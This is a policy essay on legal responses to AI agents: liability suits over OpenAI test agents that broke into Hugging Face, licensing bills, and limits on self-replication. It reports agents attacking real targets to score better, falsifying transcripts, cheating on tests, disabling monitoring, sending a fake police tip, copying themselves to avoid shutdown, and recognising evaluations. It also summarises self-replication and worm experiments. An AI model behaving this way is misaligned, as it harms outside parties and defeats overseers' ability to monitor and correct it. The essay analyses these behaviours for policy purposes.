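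The question is more open for released systems. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and adds negligence claims in case the strict liability claims fail. Florida also pleads strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

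The distinction between released and unreleased systems makes more sense for toasters than for AI agents, because a prototype toaster in a workshop rarely hurts strangers, while an agent under test can reach them through the internet. If strict liability begins only at release, a developer has less reason to be careful while its models are least predictable and their safeguards are off. The developer may also run very many instances at that stage. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests.

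### Developer, deployer or user

In the July case, OpenAI built the model, ran it and set its task. The case therefore does not settle how courts should divide blame when two or more parties share those roles, as they will in most future cases.

Courts have tended to hold a company responsible when it uses AI to deal with the public. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and lost. A German court has held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check them. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

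Both cases concern statements a company made to the public through AI it had deployed for that purpose. A break-in goes beyond the assigned task. Under the rule for human employees, a court would ask whether the act was closely enough connected with the job. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test targets, and they attacked a real company to score better. That is more like an employee breaking the rules to meet a sales target, for which the employer may well have to pay, than an employee committing a burglary after work.

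Suppose a bookkeeping firm had rented the same model to sort invoices, and the model had broken into a bank. The firm would know nothing about the model's tendency to attack computers, while the developer might know a great deal. Making the firm pay would still discourage it from renting such models, but the firm might not know which ones to avoid. A user who merely typed in a request would have even less information, and should pay only if the request was dangerous or the user ignored a clear warning.

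Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that borrows from medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people modify |
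| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Medieval communities held owners responsible for their dogs but tried to eliminate wolves. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but it fits the pit bull category better because the agents belonged to a known company that could stop the tests and had money to pay. These categories are useful mainly because they separate a system that has escaped its owner's control, where liability can still work, from one that has no owner.

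Even when the owner is known, it can be hard to establish who did what. Weinstock warns that an agent may divide a task among thousands of others until no person can easily reconstruct the decisions. METR had about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it considered often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A court does not need to know which agent did the damage when one company owns them all, but if these agents had belonged to twenty companies, dividing the damages would have depended on the transcripts.

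### What California has to prove

Bonta's complaint avoids several of these problems. As a public official suing under the Unfair Competition Law, he does not have to show that the state lost money. He claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, alleging that it promised secure test environments and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. That claim requires proof that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive, but not that OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face.

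This is probably the easiest part of the case to win, but it might do little to change which agents OpenAI runs, because a company can stop misleading the public by promising less instead of improving its safeguards.

The penalties have a similar weakness. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A penalty calculated this way increases with the amount of marketing, but to deter risky tests, it would need to increase with the number or danger of the agents.

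A public nuisance claim addresses OpenAI's conduct more directly. Bonta has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and required them to help pay for its removal. Bonta can use OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew of the danger.

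Lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face is over, that it harmed one company rather than the public, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Bonta answers that the threat continues. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. But attacks discovered later did not necessarily happen after July. Bot Mutiny, for example, dates an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal to June. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If Bonta proves a continuing danger, a judge could order specific containment measures, which would affect how many risky agents OpenAI can run far more than the penalties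 would.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Developers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

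The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a similar presumption can help a victim who shows that a defect is likely. That would help in cases involving models that even their makers cannot fully explain. Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

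The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. The attack came too early for it to apply, and only natural persons can claim, not companies. It covers only injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally, so it would not cover the theft of a company's data.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims, including companies, who sue for carelessness under national law. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a developer's or user's fault led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses harmed by an agent therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules.

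The directive's treatment of open models may matter most for the spread of AI systems. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. European businesses therefore have a reason to prefer models whose developers will share liability costs, while hobbyists can keep copying any model.

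### Why Bessent prefers existing law

Bessent, like Sacks, prefers existing liability law to new rules. He told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". The administration has also made demands without a statute. Stanciuc reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and fix any harm.

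This view has some merit, since judges can apply old principles to new technology without waiting for Congress, and the July case involves a rich, identifiable company accused of a good deal of carelessness. But Bessent's principle describes strict liability for developers, which current law imposes only in special cases. Anyone who took the statement literally would have to support a new statute.

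Weil's objection that an agent can do something criminal for a person while nobody is liable holds up under different facts. Suppose a developer has tested its agent carefully. A shop asks the agent to collect competitors' public prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get better data. Neither company intended the break-in or was careless, and the supplier cannot point to a reasonable alternative design because no safer one is known. AB 316 does not help the supplier, because neither company needs to blame the agent's autonomy to avoid liability. The supplier bears the loss, the shop gets useful data, and agents that behave this way become more attractive to run.

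Existing law also leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved: a liable company may not have enough money to pay the damages it owes. The four advocacy groups cite Anthropic's November 2026 stock market filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The lawsuits also weaken the contrast between liability and rules, because LASST, California and the four groups all ask a judge to control what companies do in future. Florida went further in September and asked for a temporary order blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If judges grant such requests, they will be setting safety rules case by case, and those rules will bind only the companies that have been sued.

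### Whether the case has changed what companies deploy

So far there is no good public evidence that the break-in or the lawsuits have changed which AI systems companies deploy. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These changes may be valuable, but they affect how OpenAI runs agents rather than which ones it deploys. The prototype behind the attack was never meant for release, so leaving it unreleased does not show that liability worked.

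The prototype's traits could still spread if OpenAI used it to train or select later models. METR understood that OpenAI had not implemented a check that the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully with an answer they had already worked out. If such scores helped decide which model to develop further, models that cheated successfully would have more successors. Liability would not correct this, because cheating inside a company's own test leaves no outside victim who could sue.

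Better evidence would come from deployment records showing how many hours each lineage ran before and after July, which releases the company delayed or cancelled, and what reasons its managers recorded at the time. If insurers began to charge more for particular models and customers then moved to others, that would be a fairly clear sign that liability was affecting copying.

The investigator would also need a comparison with companies that nobody had sued. Suppose that agents with a record of break-ins fall from 40% to 30% of OpenAI's agent hours, while similar agents fall from 40% to 35% at comparable companies that weren't sued. Only the extra five percentage points could plausibly be due to the suits against OpenAI, and even those might be due to bad publicity. The comparison would also miss any effect on rivals that changed their practices for fear of being sued next. Changes that OpenAI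 made before LASST sued on September 29 might be due to fear of a lawsuit, but not to an actual lawsuit.

A fall in reported incidents would be poor evidence that incidents had become rarer, because lawsuits give companies a reason to report less. LASST took much of its account from the reports that OpenAI and METR published. METR acknowledged that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this had influenced its judgment while editing. A company that investigated nothing would have given LASST much less to work with. Unless the law requires every developer to report serious incidents, liability may favour companies that know little about what their agents do.

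## Deciding which systems may be deployed

*Licensing* forbids a company to deploy a system until an authority has approved it. A company that does not investigate its systems may do well under liability, because victims have little evidence to use against it, but it would do badly under licensing. Licensing also takes effect earlier, since the authority decides whether customers may have any copies, while a court can make existing copies less profitable.

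A legislature that wants to require approval before deployment has to decide which systems need it, what the developer must prove, who runs the tests, what conditions come with approval, and when the authority can withdraw it. Most AI laws now in force settle none of these questions, because they let the company decide whether to release a model.

### From licensing to disclosure and back

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a U.S. Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and enforcement that might include licences.

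President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it did not require licences. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. None of the newer state bills it examined contained a shutdown requirement. Federal politicians returned to the idea of requiring a shutdown capability in July, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

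### Which measures can stop a release

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California and Illinois give them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only Illinois requires annual outside audits, starting in 2028. Under any of the three laws, a developer could publish a weak framework, follow it and still release a dangerous model.

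The federal government briefly considered compulsory review in spring 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June lets companies decide whether to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

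The government can also restrict deployment through export controls. In June the Commerce Department imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop the public use of a model that one company hosts. It also shows that improvised controls can be clumsy, since these cut off users they did not cover.

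Several bills would create a power specifically for deciding which AI systems may be deployed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers to assess their safety measures. The verifiers' reports would not determine whether a model could be released. Developers would also have to register, but they would only have to list names, offices, owners and contacts on the form, with no information about safety. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for the companies covered, since the bill applies only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

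The bill's main power to stop a model is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, which requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly describes the bill as a visibility measure backed by a strong enforcement power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version of the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, another Democrat, pressed for a September committee session and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's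 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The maximum fines would be $2 million a day for lacking this ability and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call. A cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so its reach is still unclear.

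Senate negotiators have discussed a draft with a broader power, under which the government could block the release of certain models and companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that developers would also owe a duty of care, and that the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators had published no text when the talks stalled in late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

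The two newest proposals come closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before any release of an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which suggests that companies have less choice about voluntary review than it appears. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

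| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | No |
| June executive order | In force | No, review is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | In an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | In an emergency |
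| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | Yes, if the government judges a model unsafe |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if the government judges a model unsafe |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Yes, every release needs approval |

The difference between an emergency power and a licence matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The government has to find a danger before it can use an emergency power, so the model keeps spreading in the meantime, whereas a licensing requirement blocks deployment until the developer shows that the model is safe enough.

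### China's prior-approval system

Since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect, China has restricted which generative AI services companies may offer the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration is officially a filing, but the authorities test the service and can refuse to register it, so in practice it works as a licence.

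A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical pass marks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The last limit is sensible, because without it a model that refused everything would pass easily.

By the end of 2024 the national authority had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Companies that built a product on an already registered model could use a simpler local procedure. This gives registered models an advantage as a base for other products, so registration affects which model lineages spread as well as which services open.

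The Chinese experience weakens the claim that prior approval must cripple an AI industry. While these rules were in force, Alibaba's Qwen became the open model family that developers most often build on. But the Chinese experience provides little evidence about whether a licence can prevent catastrophes. The tests mainly concern the content of a service's answers, and a test with a 90% pass mark could not detect a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses internally.

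### Which systems need approval

Most American proposals use the computing power used in training to decide which models to cover. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, so it can tell whether the rules will apply. The usual threshold is still 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on models above 10²⁵, and lets officials designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These estimates depend on what developers disclose.

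Training methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold covers less over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, and a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take about 5 × 10²⁵ next year and fall outside the American rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

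Distillation creates a similar gap. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but New York's legislators dropped the provision. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on related grounds, warning that small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires verification only if a developer has both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would be exempt from verification.

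Testing for dangerous abilities matches the rule to the risk much better than a compute threshold does, but somebody has to test a model to know whether the rule covers it, and a model might underperform on purpose. A workable compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide which models take a short test, and the test results to decide which ones need a full licence. Officials should also be able to designate a model that falls below the threshold, as they can in Europe.

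### What the developer has to prove

An authority can ask whether a model's risk is below a fixed limit or whether its benefits exceed its risks. The FRONTIER Act uses the second test. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model would pass this test. A rule that allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster would reject it.

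Weighing benefits against risks avoids banning a very useful model because of a small danger, but it also lets a developer use optimistic sales forecasts to justify a large danger. The bill also does not specify the baseline for measuring benefits. If customers could already get $150 billion of the $200 billion in benefits from an existing model, the new one would add only $50 billion and would fail the test.

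Legislators must also decide who defines acceptable risk. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which defends an earlier version of the Obernolte–Trahan plan, compares verification to a car crash test and notes that CAISI, not the company, would set the standard. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers not to write detailed technical standards into law because the best methods change. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set standards that models must meet. Regulators can update such standards faster than Congress can amend a statute, which partly addresses King's concern.

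### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best, but they profit when those models are approved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped write Europe's code of practice for these models, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". If developers don't assess their own models, private verifiers or the government would have to.

Private verifiers can hire specialists quickly and try different methods, but developers may choose the verifiers most likely to approve their models. If one verifier passes 95% of models and another passes 80%, the lenient one will attract more customers. Selection then favours lenient verifiers as well as models that pass easily. The FRONTIER Act is meant to counter this by licensing verifiers. A verifier that passes an inadequately protected model can lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

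This rule may lead some verifiers to report too many defects, since listing every conceivable one is an easy way to protect a licence. They otherwise have little to fear under the bill, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. It would be better for the authority to assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The bill already lets officials order a repeat assessment, but it lets the developer choose the verifier.

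Government testers do not depend on developers for business and can use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. But they compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that wants its own companies to win may press its testers to approve a model. The choice between government and private testers divided the Senate negotiators too. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

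### Conditions and withdrawal

An authority could approve a system in stages, first allowing 1,000 instances and permitting more as evidence accumulates. If each instance does 1,000 tasks a day and no task fails for three days, the authority can be 95% confident that the failure rate in this kind of use is below one in a million. It could then allow 10,000 instances. The method works only if someone would notice a failure, so it suits quick, visible mistakes better than slow or hidden ones.

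Under the SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. These requirements could prevent AI systems from developing their successors without human involvement, a form of replication that a licence to sell a model would not address.

The main model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a licence that applies only to public release would not have covered it either. The SAFE AI Act requires tests before internal deployment too, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can restrict development and internal use as well as release.

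Those orders cover an unusually wide range of models derived from the restricted one. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any version made by further training, compression or merging with another model. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by distilling the model. A first order can last up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Violators can face fines of $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison.

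However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights earlier and runs them independently would probably be free to continue. The technical shutdown ability that the Lieu–Moran bill requires has the same limit, so the authority has to decide on open weights before they are published. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk report, but the developer can publish the report and the weights at the same time.

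The July text would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials cited such a risk to justify export controls like those of June 2026, a court could declare the controls unenforceable. This would protect companies from improvised shutdowns, but it would make the quality of the new procedure much more important.

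### When a model recognises the test

Licensing favours whichever systems pass the test. Refusing a licence amounts to the largest possible replication penalty. In Lo and Zhao's model, when evaluators make mistakes, such a penalty can favour systems that fake good behaviour. A system that can tell a test from real work could pass without changing how it behaves for customers.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose that in 96% of these tests, a model considers that it might be in an evaluation. Good results are then weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed, because few of the tests show how it behaves when it hasn't considered that possibility.

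Such a figure would not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, or that it would behave badly otherwise. The model may also consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one. For comparison, a regulator most needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of them. If it is suspicious in 10% of real tasks, it misbehaves in 4.5% of those, more than twenty times the rate in tests. But if it is suspicious in 90% of real tasks, the rate is only 0.5%. A model that also suspects a test during most real tasks is therefore a smaller problem for a licensing authority than one that can tell tests from real tasks.

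An evaluator could look only at the 4% of cases in which the model did not raise the possibility that it was being tested. Out of 1,000 cases, that leaves 40, and even if the model behaved well in all of them, the evaluator could rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Those cases may also be unusual, and a model may recognise a test without showing it in its reasoning.

More realistic tests would help, such as tests built from records of real tasks with customers' details removed. But a developer that keeps training a model against such tests may teach it to spot smaller differences between tests and real work. An authority should therefore allow only a limited release when a model passes a test, and base wider approval on checks of its real work. Developers cannot release open weights in this limited way. If a model recognises most tests, the case for barring its developer from publishing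 the weights is therefore much stronger than the case for barring the developer from hosting the model.

### Incumbents, capture and delay

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. An application that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 40% at one earning $50 million. Approved lineages also gain users while a newcomer waits for a decision. If only two or three lineages remain, a hidden fault in one can affect much of the economy.

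Exempting small developers reduces their burden, and the FRONTIER Act does this by adding duties as companies grow. But an exemption based on size lets a small company release a dangerous model. It would be safer to exempt models that pass a short capability test and to charge licence fees in proportion to the number of instances a company runs. A small company would then pay little, but it would still need approval for a dangerous model.

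*Regulatory capture* happens when an authority comes to serve the companies it regulates. CSIS found that the same handful of AI companies had advised legislators in both America and Europe, and that requirements for outside evaluation disappeared from the California and New York bills amid industry opposition. This shows that the companies have influence, but it is also evidence against the view that strict licensing simply benefits them, since they would have less reason to oppose rigorous tests if they expected to gain from them. They may prefer licensing with an easy test, which would keep out newcomers without restraining established companies.

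Publishing each verdict and comparing it with later incidents would make capture easier to detect. If models that one office approved cause far more serious incidents than similar models that another office approved, somebody should investigate the first office.

If a model would otherwise be ahead of its rivals for six months, a 60-day review uses up a third of that lead. It also deprives people of a useful product in the meantime. A deadline limits the delay, but lawmakers must also decide what happens when the authority misses it. Automatic approval would reward companies for submitting more applications than the authority can handle, while automatic refusal would ban systems that an underfunded authority had no time to review. Charging higher fees for urgent reviews and spending the money on extra testers would be fairer than either.

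The other drawback is that the system takes time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Between 1.5 and 6 generations of AI systems would pass before the main tests began, based on Lo and Zhao's estimate of how long a generation lasts.

These drawbacks are easier to justify for some releases than for others. If a company hosts a model, the government can order it to stop, so a short review followed by close monitoring may be enough. If the government mistakenly lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, it can't undo the release, so avoiding that mistake is well worth a delay of several months.

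## Limiting self-copying and the acquisition of money, accounts and servers

A licence may allow a company to release an agent, but the agent might then start more copies than anyone approved. To prevent this, a rule has to deny the agent at least one of the things it needs to replicate: the model's weights, a machine to run them on, money or credentials to get that machine, and a way to keep running when people try to stop it.

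| What the agent needs | Possible limit | Who would enforce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store them where agents cannot read or send them; refuse permission to publish dangerous models | Developers, a licensing authority | Models that anyone can already download |
| A place to run | Require a person to approve each new server; secure devices against intruders | Server companies, device makers | Private hardware and badly protected devices |
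| Money or credentials | Cap spending, issue passwords that expire, freeze accounts | Deployers, banks, cryptocurrency companies | Stolen passwords and stolen computing time |
| Persistence | Make every copy stop unless a person renews it; remove strays | Deployers, server companies, police | Copies that no longer obey the expiry date |

Some of these limits work only against certain agents. A spending cap, for example, would stop an agent that rents servers but not one that breaks into them, because breaking in takes no money.

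### What the tests have shown

Researchers at Fudan University ran the first widely noticed test of self-replication by AI agents. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two agents to copy themselves on the machine they were running on. An agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. A copy counted only if it ran separately and could do everything the original could. But the agents already had the weights, the machine and permission, so the test covered only the technical work of setting up a copy.

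The same group then tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. Its four areas are obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, running them on new machines, and persisting there. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of tries can meet that standard, so these results do not show that Claude could have completed the whole process.

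In 2026 Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could both break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself successfully in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of such runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. In a separate trial, the Qwen model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in under three hours after a single instruction.

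*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. The worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached as many as seven generations of copies. Captured machines with GPUs ran the model for copies on weaker machines. No AI company was supplying the model, so none could have stopped the worm by cutting off service.

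The newest experiments test whether cheap devices would be enough for a model to replicate. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warn that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that these Anthropic researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

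In another of their tests, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open model, spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. When they could leave notes, later copies inherited information that wasn't stored in the weights, and the success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

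Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show a model spreading by itself across household devices. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success and expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate. The worm that Guan and colleagues built is better evidence of present danger, since it ran on the machines it captured.

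These tests measured what agents can do when told to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether they would do so unasked. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts, even as success rates on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But the second Fudan study found cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. The researchers had designed that situation to provoke copying, so it shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

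### Surviving outside a test

A lineage grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it. In the third link of one chain, the larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in about 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. At that rate, each copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines to replace itself, compared with three at the smaller model's rate of 33%.

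Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of each target machine, and each machine had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. They think the main obstacle outside a test is finding servers that have the right GPUs and are open to attack. The researchers in all these tests controlled the machines, so nobody has measured how long a line of copies would survive if the machines' owners wanted to remove it.

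Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express survival as a race between copying and removal:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. Suppose that a lineage would double every three days if nobody interfered, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If people remove half the copies every ten days, the lineage still doubles about every 4.3 days. Starting from one copy, there would be about 16,000 after 60 days, compared with a million if nobody removed any. To stop the growth, people would have to remove half the copies every three days.

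The calculation assumes that the lineage never runs out of machines, but a real one eventually would. On the other hand, companies employ people to look for intruders, while hardly anyone monitors a television box.

### A ban on release and the Beijing red line

Müller and colleagues proposed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry endorsed it. The ban would not deter criminals who already break hacking laws, but it would let prosecutors bring a case against a careless experimenter before anyone was harmed.

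It is difficult to define a self-replicating agent for the purposes of a ban. If the term covers any system that can copy itself when told to, the ban would have applied to 11 of the 32 systems in the second Fudan study, all built on models that people could already download. A definition limited to agents designed to spread would miss an agent that starts copying itself because this helps with another task. A ban on releasing an agent without effective limits on its copying would avoid both problems, because a court could examine the precautions as well as the agent's abilities.

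Scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed a broader red line at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. Under their statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This applies to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would include an agent that trains a successor, which a ban on copying weights would not cover.

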